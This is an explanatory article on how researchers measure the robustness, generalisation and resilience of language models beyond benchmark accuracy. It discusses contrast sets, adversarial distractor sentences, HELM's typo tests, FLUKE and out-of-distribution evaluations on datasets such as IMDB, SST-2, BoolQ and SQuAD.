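# Measuring the resilience of AI systems alongside their accuracy

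## What accuracy, generalisation, robustness and resilience mean

Researchers and developers usually compare AI systems by accuracy, the share of questions on a fixed test that a system answers correctly. Accuracy is easy to measure and to rank by, but a system that scores well on a test can do much worse when the questions come from another source, are worded differently, or are partly garbled by a fault. In *AI Resilience*, a white paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Spleiss (2024) urged regulators to put the resilience of AI systems before their performance, partly on the ground that a market-driven industry will neglect whatever brings in no revenue.

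Whether that advice is good depends on what "resilience" means. Researchers use the word and related terms for several different things they measure, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. A rule that puts "resilience" first therefore has no definite meaning until its writers say which one they mean.

### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, used to score and compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the known one. Exact matching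 is by far the most common metric, used at least in part by 81% of the benchmarks. The ability being measured is often much less clear, and where benchmarks included a definition of it, 47.8% of the definitions were contested.

The builders of a classic benchmark collect examples, each a piece of text with its correct answer, and split them into a training set, a test set and often a smaller development set. Developers train their system on the texts and answers in the training set, and use the development set, if there is one, to choose between versions. They don't train the system on the test set. Accuracy is the fraction of test questions the system answers correctly.

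Evaluators hold the test set back because systems memorise their training data, so a training score can overstate how well a system handles new questions. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a simple statistical model on their reading-comprehension questions and scored it by how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. It scored 91.7% on the questions it had trained on and 51.0% on development questions from other articles in the same collection.

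This scheme is somewhat harder to apply to large language models, because we can only partly tell which data they have seen. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text, which may include old test questions. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing existing exams and datasets makes this overlap more likely.

Benchmarks rank systems by giving them the same test. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine English-language tasks and provides a website for ranking systems. Entrants run their system on the test questions and upload its answers, and the site scores each task and ranks the systems by their average score. The correct answers for four of the datasets are private, which makes cheating harder. Once the leading systems all score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

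### Two tasks and four datasets

Two tasks recur throughout the research on accuracy and resilience: judging whether a film review is favourable, and answering questions about a passage of text. Each has two standard datasets. (The sample items below are invented.)

*Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011), which researchers call IMDB, contains 50,000 labelled reviews from the film site IMDb, split evenly into training and test sets. Reviews with seven or more stars out of ten are labelled positive and those with four or fewer negative, in equal numbers; those in between are excluded. A positive review might read: "I nearly left after half an hour and I'm glad I didn't. The last act is the best thing she has filmed." No film appears in both sets, so a classifier gains little by learning to associate particular titles with good reviews.

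SST-2 applies the same classification to single sentences from film reviews, such as "a handsome film with nothing in it" (negative). It is one of the nine tasks in GLUE, has about 67,000 training sentences and 1,800 test sentences, and is scored by accuracy.

BoolQ is a dataset of about 16,000 yes/no questions that people typed into Google, 3,200 of them in the test set. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *BoolQ*, paired each question with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. A typical item would pair "can you take a bike on the night ferry" with a paragraph stating that the night crossing carries foot passengers only, so the answer is no. A system that always answers yes scores about 62%, because yes is the more common answer. Human accuracy is about 90%, measured by checking 110 of the dataset's answers against answers that three of its authors had agreed on. The two sets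 differed in eleven cases, of which six were debatable and five were clear misreadings by the annotator. Most test answers come from a single annotator, so even a perfect reader would score a few points below 100%.

In SQuAD the answer is a stretch of words from the passage. Given "The bridge opened in 1931, after a fire had delayed the works by two years" and the question "What held up construction?", a system should pick out "a fire". Paid online workers wrote the 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the articles at random, 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. They report exact match, which requires the whole answer to match, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough", exact match is zero and F1 is two thirds, because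 both returned words are correct but the reference answer has four, not counting articles. People score 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the difference comes from minor disagreements like this over which words to include.

### Telling the terms apart

Data are *in-distribution* when they come from the same source, and by the same route, as the data a system's developers trained or tuned it on. The test half of IMDB is in-distribution for a classifier trained on the other half, because although the films differ, the website, the format and the rule for turning stars into labels are the same. *Out-of-distribution* data come from a different source, period, style or population. The single sentences of SST-2 are out-of-distribution for that classifier, though the task is still to decide whether the writer liked the film. A six-star review from IMDb is also out-of-distribution,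 because the dataset has none. The difference between the old data and the new is called a *distribution shift*.

Shifts vary in degree. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published an account of a Stanford team's work that illustrates this with a model for spotting tumours in medical images. Images from the same scanner as the training images are in-distribution. The team calls images from another hospital's scanner near-distribution. It uses "out-of-distribution" in a narrower sense, which covers a type of tumour absent from the training data. The best the model can do then is flag the image as unfamiliar and leave the diagnosis to someone else.

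*Generalisation* means staying accurate on data the system did not see in training, whether that data is in-distribution or out-of-distribution. The statistical model whose score fell from 91.7% to 51.0% on SQuAD generalised badly even though the distribution hardly shifted.

*Robustness* means keeping correct behaviour when somebody changes the input or the conditions in a specified way. For example, a review of a new film tests generalisation, while adding three typos to that review tests robustness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards body's framework for managing AI risk, combines the two as "robustness or generalizability", which it defines as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A combined definition may be enough for a policy document, but the two differ in measurement because a changed input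 can be compared with its original. If accuracy falls after an editor adds typos, the typos caused the drop, whereas a drop on reviews from another website may be due to the change of source or to those reviews being harder to judge.

When an input changes, the correct answer sometimes changes too. An *invariance test* uses changes that should not affect the label, such as a typo or a rewording. Other edits should change the label. For example, replacing "I'm glad I didn't" with "I wish I had" in the review above makes its opening negative. A *contrast set* consists of questions that people have edited slightly, usually so that the right answer changes. A classifier that ignores small edits altogether will do very well on the invariance test but badly on the contrast set.

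*Consistency* is giving the same result when a task is repeated or reworded, whether or not that result is right. A classifier that labels every review positive is perfectly consistent but has an accuracy of 50% on IMDB.

*Reliability* is a broader engineering property. NIST, following an international standard, defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For AI, it includes consistency and robustness, whether a system can signal when it is likely to be wrong, and how much harm its failures do. Two tumour models could be equally robust to a change of scanner but differ in how far their confidence can be trusted. Suppose each puts the chance of a tumour below 1% for a thousand patients. If fewer than ten of those patients have a tumour, the model's estimates are worth acting on, but if fifty do, the model is dangerous even if it works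 well with new scanners.

These properties do not always improve together, so the choice of word matters. The Stanford team tested more than 500 image models on three tasks, using five measures that ranged from in-distribution accuracy to resistance to deliberate tampering. Most of the training changes it tried improved only one measure each, though starting from a pre-trained model helped more broadly. CSET concludes that policymakers should not treat reliability or robustness as a single, easily measured property.

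### Withstanding and recovering

Resilience is the least precisely defined of these terms. In research on AI testing, it mostly means continuing to perform well under changed or adverse conditions, which includes robustness, out-of-distribution accuracy and consistency. Engineers who build power grids or computer networks usually use it to mean more than that. *Resilience*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, lists anticipating a disruption, absorbing its effects, adapting to it, and recovering within the time the mission allows.

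Both uses appear in official definitions. NIST's glossary of security terms has around ten definitions of resilience. Most include recovery, and several add that it must be rapid, but one mentions only the ability to maintain required capability in the face of adversity. SEBoK's *Resilience (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, gives both ideas without favouring either.

NIST's AI framework describes resilience in two ways. It first calls AI systems resilient if they "withstand unexpected adverse events" or unforeseen shifts in how and where people use them, or if they keep working through change and degrade gracefully when necessary. The next paragraph describes resilience as "the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event". A system might meet either description and fail the other. For example, two classifiers might each sort a website's incoming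 film reviews by sentiment with 90% accuracy until a software fault starts deleting the word "not". The first drops to 85% and stays there for a week because nobody notices. The second drops to 60%, which sets off an alarm, and is back at 90% within ten minutes because the engineers kept a clean copy of the input. The first classifier withstands the fault better, but the second recovers and makes fewer mistakes over the week.

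Spleiss's white paper, which asks regulators to put resilience first, shifts between these meanings and adds some of its own. It first equates AI resilience with generalisation and adaptability to new tasks. It then says that HELM, a large Stanford suite of language-model tests, checks resilience by whether a model performs well on two very different datasets, IMDB and BoolQ. As described, this would test breadth, since neither dataset is an altered version of the other. Spleiss finally proposes a definition from psychology with three components, each given a score. They are resistance, bouncing back and "plasticity" (lasting change after stress, for better or worse). Spleiss also calls bouncing back "resilience", so the word refers to both the whole and one of its parts.

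Nearly all the benchmark evidence is about withstanding disruption rather than recovering from it. This is hard to avoid because a benchmark is a set of separate questions with each answer marked, which leaves no period in which something could break and be repaired. Recovery also depends heavily on what surrounds the model, such as monitoring, backups and people on call, which a list of test questions doesn't include.

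### Two classifiers with the same score

Suppose two sentiment classifiers, A and B, each label 90 of 100 film reviews correctly. An editor then rewords all 100 without changing the verdicts, so that "I was bored within ten minutes" becomes "Ten minutes in, I'd had enough". A labels 88 of the reworded reviews correctly and B labels 70. The classifiers are equally accurate on the original reviews, but A is much more robust to rewording, since its accuracy falls by 2 percentage points while B's falls by 20.

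Consistency is harder to work out from the totals, because losses and gains cancel out. A may have lost two reviews and gained none, or lost twelve and gained all ten that it had got wrong at first. With only two possible labels, the changed answers are exactly the losses and gains, so A gave the same label to both versions of between 78 and 98 reviews. B lost 20 more reviews than it gained and could have gained at most 10, so its figure is between 60 and 80. Because the ranges overlap slightly, B could be the more consistent of the two, though this is very unlikely. Only a record of the individual answers would show which is more consistent.

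A drop in accuracy can also be due to chance. On a test of 100 reviews, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 3 points, so A's small loss could easily be luck, but B's is far too large for that. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

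## Experiments that edit the test questions

The most direct way to find out whether a benchmark score would hold up on different questions is to change the questions. Researchers take a test set such as IMDB or BoolQ, edit its items according to some rule, run the same system on both versions and compare the scores. Because each edited question is paired with its original, a drop in accuracy points to the edit as the cause. But some edits change the right answer, so the comparison only works if the researchers know the right answer to the edited question.

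### Edits that keep the answer and edits that reverse it

Suppose an IMDB review contains the sentence "The last act is the best thing she has filmed". If an editor misspells the first word as "teh", the review is still positive, and a classifier that now labels it negative has failed an invariance test.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made the opposite sort of edit in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. The writer of one IMDB review had high hopes for a film, "was extremely tolerant" and "felt quite sick by the end". The researchers changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", and left everything else alone, including a remark about the film's bad review in the paper. These edits changed the correct label from negative to positive.

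BoolQ allows the same two edits. One of its passages says that the White House has been the home of every US president since John Adams in 1800. The answer to the question "Does the president live in the White House?" is yes, and it stays yes if an editor puts the question in lowercase. Gardner and colleagues replaced the question with "Did George Washington live in the White House?", whose answer is no because Washington was president before Adams.

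Neither test is much use alone, since a classifier that ignores small edits passes the first, where the correct answer stays the same, but fails the second, where the edit reverses it. When there are only two possible answers, a system that gives the same answer to the original and the reversed version must get exactly one of them wrong.

### A distracting sentence in SQuAD

The later experiments all cite *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), an early experiment on SQuAD. Jia and Liang left the questions unchanged and added a sentence to the end of the passage. The sentence looks like an answer but is about something else. For example, one passage says that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. They added a sentence about a quarterback, Jeff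 Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. A system that had correctly answered "John Elway" then answered "Jeff Dean".

A program wrote the first draft of these sentences. It altered the question by swapping nouns and adjectives for their opposites, and names and numbers for similar ones. For example, a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution became one about NBC and foreign distribution. The program then picked a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list (here "Central Park") and used about 50 hand-written rules to turn the question and answer into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar, which gave up to five versions of each sentence, and other workers threw out any version that was still ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer. The program tried the remaining versions on the system under test and kept the one that produced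 the worst answer.

On 1,000 questions, the average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, while people's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Some of the human drop reflects occasional slips rather than misleading sentences, because each question was scored on the worst of up to five attempts. Jia and Liang also ran a fairer comparison, adding one sentence chosen at random. People then scored 89.2%, a loss of 3 points, and the systems averaged about 47%, a loss of 29.

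The added sentences also changed the ranking. An ensemble version of ReasoNet had the highest ordinary score, 81.1%, but dropped to 39.4%. One version of Mnemonic Reader started at 78.5% and fell to 46.6%, the highest score on the altered passages. Dynamic Chunk Reader was almost 11 points behind the BiDAF ensemble on the original passages but almost 4 points ahead on the altered ones. Ordinary accuracy still had some predictive value, since the simple statistical model released with SQuAD finished last on both.

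These systems predate large language models, so we can learn little about current AI from their scores, but the explanation for their errors has remained more relevant. Researchers already knew that image classifiers were too sensitive and could misclassify images because of noise too faint for people to see. The reading systems had the opposite fault, which Jia and Liang called overstability. They treated a sentence with the right words as an answer even though its meaning was quite different. To test for this directly, a researcher has to change the meaning and see whether the system's answer changes too.

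### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues edited test questions from ten datasets because online workers who write thousands of items fall into habits, and a system can learn those habits instead of the task. In one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the pairs where it does. A feature like this, which predicts the right answer in one dataset but isn't what the task is about, is called a shortcut. An ordinary test set can't expose it, because the test questions reflect the same writing habits as the training questions.

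Their remedy was the contrast set, which groups a test item with versions of it that experts have edited by hand. The edits are small, so any quirks of the original stay in place. The editors were language researchers who knew the dataset well and in most cases had built it. They worked without looking at any model's answers, to avoid aiming their edits at that model's weaknesses.

Editing test questions is slow. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 IMDB reviews. For BoolQ, one person wrote 339 new questions based on 70 originals and a second person checked them, which took about 16 hours.

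The team then tested a strong model of the time on each dataset, using BERT for IMDB and RoBERTa for BoolQ. Developers train both language models first on general text and then on the task.

| | IMDB (BERT) | BoolQ (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original items | 93.8% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy on edited items | 84.2% | 71.1% |
| Contrast sets with every item right | 77.8% | 59.0% |
| People, original and edited items | 94.3% and 93.9% | not tested |

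BERT misclassified 6.2% of the original IMDB reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones. The edits reversed the correct label, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored only about 6% on the edited reviews, and BERT clearly responded to most of them. Each IMDB contrast set is a pair of reviews, and BERT got at least one wrong in 22% of the pairs. That is almost exactly the sum of its two error rates, so it can have got both wrong in hardly any pairs. In nearly every failure, it gave both reviews the same label. People found the edited reviews no harder than the originals, so it is difficult to blame the editing.

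The BoolQ result is harder to interpret. It is based on only 70 contrast sets, so the 59.0% has a standard error of about 6 points. Each set has nearly five edited questions on average. If RoBERTa's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got fewer than one in five sets of that size entirely right. It got about three in five, which suggests that its mistakes were concentrated on certain passages.

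Nobody measured how well people do on the edited BoolQ questions, so some of RoBERTa's 15-point drop may just reflect harder questions. In the George Washington example, the passage doesn't say that Washington came before Adams, so the edited question requires a bit of history that the original doesn't. Across all ten datasets, the drops ranged from 4.6 to 25.7 points.

### HELM

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford evaluation known as HELM, included both kinds of edit. It tested 30 language models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks, usually with five solved examples in the prompt, and measured robustness alongside accuracy and five other properties.

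For the invariance test, a program converts the question to lower case and contracts phrases such as "it is" to "it's". It tries to misspell each word with a probability of one in ten, but can only change words that appear in its list of common misspellings. It also replaces each space with one to three spaces. HELM then scores the worst case, so a model gets credit for a question only if it does well on every version. The team ran this test on 14 of the 16 tasks, leaving out the two summarisation tasks because it is hard to say how a good summary should change when the source text has typos.

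Edits that reverse the answer are much harder to automate, so the team reused the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues had written. These existed for only two of HELM's core tasks, IMDB and BoolQ. The team kept only the BoolQ edits that change the answer.

This probably explains why Spleiss mistook HELM's resilience check for a comparison between two very different datasets. HELM uses both datasets, one of film reviews and one of yes/no questions, but it compares each only with an edited version of itself.

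Liang and colleagues explain that they left out distribution shift because measuring it would have required test sets labeled by source or population, as well as information about each model's training data. The misreading matters because a regulator who followed it would reward models for doing well at two unrelated tasks, and such models can still misclassify a review when someone changes two words in it.

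Across HELM's tasks, accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on both. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this partly depends on how they measured robustness. If the original question is one of the versions scored for robustness, as HELM's lowest scores suggest, then a model that gets the original wrong also loses robustness credit for that question, so a model with 50% accuracy can't have robust accuracy above 50%. When models differ widely in accuracy, as these 30 did, a scoring rule like this will produce a fairly strong correlation even if some models handle typos much better than others.

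Some drops were much larger. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but it fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the program edited the text. This 34-point drop is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, where Liang and colleagues write that drops on question answering were consistently 5 to 10 points and that the most accurate models had no especially large ones. The drop also means that the typical result is a poor guide to what a particular model will do on a particular task.

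On IMDB, many of the leading models scored around 95%, so small losses changed their ranking. GPT-NeoX was among the most accurate at 94.8%, but typos and spacing changes lowered its score to 91.2%, outside the top ten. Text-davinci-002 lost less than one point.

Models looked less resilient on the contrast sets. GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University, was the most accurate model on IMDB. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 points under the automatic edits and by 8.7 points, from 95.6% to 86.9%, under the hand-written reversals. Liang and colleagues conclude that automatic edits may understate how fragile models are. If HELM's 86.9% requires both versions of a review to be right, the comparable BERT figure is 77.8%, so GLM was still a clear improvement.

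On BoolQ, every model did much worse on the contrast sets. The most striking case is the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with an accuracy of 55% and a robustness of 3.6%. Liang and colleagues place it in a cluster of models with moderate accuracy and very low robustness. But a system that always answered yes would score higher than 55% on the full BoolQ test. A model that guesses, or gives nearly every question the same answer, will almost never get a question and all its reversals right.

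The same goes for babbage, a small OpenAI model that scored 52% on IMDB, where random guessing would score 50%, and 8.6% on the contrast sets. Random guessing would label both reviews in a pair correctly 25% of the time, so babbage must have been giving both reviews the same label in most pairs. Neither model had much skill for the edits to disrupt, and the contrast sets show that their original scores were close to worthless.

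### Getting a language model to write the edits

Gardner and colleagues doubted that edits that reverse the answer could be automated, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. Five years later, language models could do many of these tasks. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit test items in 17 ways, and people then checked the results. The edits include typos, changes in capitalization, switches from active to passive voice, negation, slang, Singaporean English, and names from parts of the world that are probably rare in training data.

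FLUKE covers six tasks, including judging sentences from film reviews, solving the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and following detailed writing instructions. It tested three small models trained on the task (BERT, GPT-2 and T5), three general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) and two reasoning models (GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1), which work through a problem before they answer. Stronger models have come out since, so the results describe models available in 2025.

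Their measure, "unrobustness", is the share of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If *o* is 1 when the model gets the original right and 0 when it doesn't, and *m* is defined the same way for the modified version, unrobustness is the average of |*m* − *o*|, as a percentage. Losses and gains therefore add up, whereas they cancel out when researchers compare only total scores.

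The table gives the averages over all types of edit for four of the tasks. Lower is better. "Pronouns" means working out which person a pronoun refers to, and "names" means finding and classifying the names in a text.

| Model | Arithmetic | Instructions | Pronouns | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | not tested | not tested | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 10.8% | 12.7% | 7.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 2.7% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 6.7% |
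| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 5.5% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 8.8% | 7.7% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.0% | 12.3% | 10.5% | 13.0% |

The reasoning models were the most stable on arithmetic, and Otmakhova and colleagues report that reasoning also helped on film reviews. On names, however, both reasoning models were less stable than BERT, which is years older and far smaller. The comparison isn't quite fair, because BERT had trained on this dataset's labelling rules while GPT-5 had only a prompt. Also, a model whose answers vary from run to run will score above zero on this measure even if nobody edits the test questions.

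Most edits to the arithmetic problems did little harm, except for negation, where unrobustness ranged from 7% for GPT-5 to 18% for Llama 3.1. In one problem, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team. The problem asks how many students are not on the team. Four girls and three boys are on it, so the answer is 17. The edited version says that a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are *not* on the team, which makes the answer 7.

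Otmakhova and colleagues see failures like this as a sign of memorisation, since a model that had memorised the original problem would still answer 17. They may be right, but a model could also make this mistake by misreading the problem. The edited version is also rather odd, because it practically gives away the answer.

Changing the numbers would be a cleaner test of memorisation. With 16 boys instead of 12, the answer to the original problem becomes 20. The wording stays as natural as before, and a program can work out the new answer without human labelling. The new numbers need to be about as easy as the old ones, or the test will measure skill at arithmetic instead.

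Making a model bigger helped only up to a point. On arithmetic, the average for Llama 3.1 fell from 10.8% with 8 billion parameters to 4.2% with 70 billion, then rose to 5.5% with 405 billion. Most of the gain was on superficial edits such as typos. For negation, the figures were 22%, 17% and 18%. Each type of edit was tested on about 100 problems, so the difference between 17% and 18% is one problem. Otmakhova and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 that somebody had modified the question, and how, but this did not consistently improve its results.

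### Bad edits and fragile scores

All of these results assume that the edited question still makes sense and that the researchers have the right answer to it. FLUKE gives some idea of how often this fails, because paid checkers reviewed most types of edit on four of the tasks. They kept 93% of the rewrites into casual English, but only 59% of the edits that swapped two people's roles in a sentence and half of those meant to replace a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix.

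An edit can also make a question impossible to answer. In a problem about counting blue birds, GPT-4o replaced one "blue" with the made-up word "sprat". Nobody can say whether a sprat bird is blue, so the team discarded the problem.

An edited sentence can be given the wrong label even when its text is fine. When people labelled the negated film-review sentences without seeing the original labels, they found that the sentiment had changed in only 53% of them. A researcher who assumed that negation always flips the label would have marked correct answers wrong on nearly half of these sentences.

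Experts also make debatable judgments. Gardner and colleagues include a BoolQ example about the film *The Fate of the Furious*, with a passage that mentions plans for a ninth and a tenth film. They edited the question to ask whether the film is "the first of multiple movies" and marked the answer as yes. It is the eighth film in the series, so there is a good case for answering no.

Testing people on the same edited questions guards against both problems, and sometimes considerably changes how the results are interpreted. On Quoref, another of the ten datasets with contrast sets, a model's score fell by 15 points, but people's scores also fell by nearly 7, so almost half of the model's drop could be due to harder or noisier questions.

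The scores also depend heavily on how the evaluator presents the question. Liang and colleagues tested Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the right continuation of a text. It scored 79.1% when they presented each option separately and 30.2% when they listed the options together, as in a multiple-choice exam. On a different task, changing the prompt format cut the accuracy of another model, BLOOM, from around 60% to 8.5%. Every typo test in HELM also involves a choice of format, although none of the typo tests changed a score this much.

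Swapping the solved examples in the prompt for others also changed accuracy, typically by up to 3 points for most models. An edit test keeps the examples fixed, so some of this variation cancels out, but GLM's loss of 1.7 points to typos on IMDB could easily have been zero or three with different examples. The choice of examples is much less likely to explain its loss of 8.7 points on the contrast sets.

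Passing one of these tests also proves less than failing it. Gardner and colleagues say of their own method that editors can try only a few of the possible changes, so a contrast set can reveal that a system has misunderstood something but can't prove that it has understood. A single robustness score also depends on the mix of edits. In FLUKE, changing capitals gave an average unrobustness of 11.5% on names but only 2.2% on arithmetic, while negation gave 7.4% on names and 24.4% on pronouns. These experiments don't measure how often each kind of change occurs in real use. HELM's designers, for example, chose to attempt to misspell one word in ten. That rate is probably too high for a service whose users mostly write careful English, and it may be too low for one whose users type on their phones in a second language.

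## Experiments that test on data from another source

Edited questions only test changes that an editor thought of, so researchers also use questions that other people collected for the same task from a different website, newspaper or period. They train or tune a system on one dataset, measure its accuracy on that dataset's test questions (its home score), then run it unchanged on the other dataset and report the gap between the two scores. If a classifier trained on IMDB gets 92% on unseen IMDB reviews and 88% on the single sentences of SST-2, the gap is 4 points.

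Testing on data from another source is closer to real use than adding typos, but a gap in accuracy is harder to interpret because the new texts are not altered versions of the original ones. The gap may arise because the new text is unfamiliar to the system, because it is harder for anyone to judge, or because the people who labelled it followed different rules.

Most of the well-known experiments date from 2019 to 2024, and many tested models that developers had tuned for a single task. Their scores are now out of date, but a gap between a model's scores on the original test data and on data from another source is just as hard to interpret for current models.

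### Film reviews, restaurants and newspapers

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared older language models with pretrained Transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. The simplest older model was a bag of words, which ignores word order. Others were LSTMs and ConvNets, two kinds of neural network that process a text as a series of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how each word is typically used).

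One experiment trained the models on SST-2, whose sentences come from professional critics, and tested them on IMDB's full-length reviews by ordinary filmgoers. Another swapped the training and test datasets.

| Model | SST-2 to SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDB | IMDB to IMDB | IMDB to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 73.9% | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| LSTM (word2vec vectors) | 87.5% | 78.0% | 89.9% | 63.7% |
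| ConvNet (word2vec vectors) | 85.3% | 81.0% | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 91.0% |

After training on IMDB, the LSTM beat the bag of words by 4 points on IMDB but trailed it by nearly 15 on SST-2, where its score of 63.7% was closer to chance than to its IMDB score. The ConvNet and BERT Base were less than a point apart on IMDB, so their IMDB scores gave little indication that BERT Base would do almost 5 points better on SST-2.

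Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the idea that pretrained models handle new data better simply because they are more accurate. The amount of training text doesn't fully explain it either. GloVe, the word vectors used in some of the older models, came from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT was trained on only about 3 billion. A larger model didn't help much, since BERT Large's gaps were at least as big as BERT Base's. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT Large, did better. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that the variety of the text matters, and perhaps the way these models learn from it, but they leave the question open.

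They also made milder shifts by splitting up the reviews from a single website. BERT Base trained on Yelp reviews of American restaurants and scored 90.8% on them. It scored between 91.0% and 92.0% on Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, while the bag-of-words model lost between 3 and 5 points. On Amazon, where the task was to predict the number of stars, BERT Base did well when it trained on men's, women's or baby clothes and was tested on another of these categories, but it did poorly when it trained on baby clothes and was tested on music.

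Even the best model did much worse on some shifts. In a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, RoBERTa's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.91 on news headlines to 0.76 on a different set of sentence pairs, also from the news.

For reading comprehension, the team divided a dataset called ReCoRD by newspaper. BERT Base trained on CNN articles got 53.2% of the CNN answers exactly right, but only 46.7% of those for the Daily Mail. When trained on the Daily Mail instead, it scored 48.2% on the Daily Mail and 51.8% on CNN. The model did better on CNN both times, so its lower Daily Mail score in the first test may not reflect brittleness. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the two halves of the dataset probably differ in difficulty.

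A system that can't handle unfamiliar text may still be able to recognise it. The team gave SST-2 classifiers text from other sources, such as newsgroup posts, and treated low confidence as a sign that a text was unfamiliar. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the outside texts, then counted how many ordinary SST-2 sentences it flagged by mistake. The LSTM with word2vec vectors flagged 92% of them, which makes the warning almost useless. RoBERTa flagged 43% and BERT Large 31%, although RoBERTa was more accurate on unfamiliar film reviews. On another measure of detection, RoBERTa and BERT Large were about equal.

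### Broader tests and harder shifts

By 2022, more than 20 systems had scored higher than humans on the GLUE leaderboard. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the training data for eight of GLUE's tasks but tested models on 15 datasets from other sources. For example, a model trained to classify sentiment on SST-2 was tested on IMDB and Yelp reviews and on product reviews from Amazon and Flipkart.

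ELECTRA-large, the best of the pretrained models, averaged 89.2% on GLUE and 74.6% on the new datasets. The average for people fell from 87.1% to 80.1%, which was still higher than any model in the comparison scored on the new datasets. Because people also lost 7 points, perhaps half of ELECTRA-large's 14.6-point loss reflects harder questions or different labels.

The remaining gap between people and ELECTRA-large is spread very unevenly across tasks. Almost half of it comes from judging whether sentences are grammatical, where people scored 59 and the model 38 on a scale based on correlation. On sentiment, the model beat people by 94.7% to 92.4%. Yang and colleagues also treat the human scores on three other tasks as provisional. GLUE-X is good evidence that the GLUE leaderboard overstated what these models could do, but the average doesn't show that they had more or less caught up with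 people on reviews.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that researchers had been making these tests too easy by choosing datasets for their popularity. One example was the standard pairing of SST and IMDB, which both contain film reviews. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, they were the third most similar of the 21 possible pairs among seven sentiment datasets. In another example, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on the Amazon test and 92.7% on IMDB. The comparison probably overstates how well the model transferred, because the Amazon test includes neutral reviews and IMDB has none, but it gives little sign that the shift was difficult.

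Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark called BOSS, which covers five tasks with 20 datasets. Each task has one large training dataset and three test datasets from other sources. They chose test datasets that were unlike the training data, and preferred those on which a trained model's performance dropped the most. The scores below are accuracy for models tuned on Amazon reviews and F1 for models tuned on SQuAD.

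| Task | Home score | Scores on the three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon: 90.9% | Film-review sentences (SST): 75.2%; tweets: 49.9%; sentences meant to be hard for models: 47.4% |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD: 93.1% | CNN articles: 63.8%; questions written to defeat models: 51.2%; quiz questions with search results: 37.5% |

These drops are far larger than any the pretrained models had on film reviews in 2020. But since Yuan and colleagues selected for large drops, the results don't measure the typical drop on a new source. They are better suited to comparing models or measuring progress on difficult cases.

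Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked which commonly used shifts were still difficult. They collected the pairs of training and test data used in 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and reran 101 of the pairs with 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters. On 14 pairs, at least one model scored above 90% on test data from the training source and lost no more than 3 points on the other dataset.

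Many of these were sentiment pairs. The largest T5 model, trained on SST-2, scored 96.0% there, 95.3% on IMDB and 97.5% on Yelp. A version of DeBERTa trained on IMDB scored 91.4% there and 91.1% on SST-2, a shift on which the LSTM had lost 26 points. Tweets remained harder, and the best model trained on IMDB lost nearly 8 points on them.

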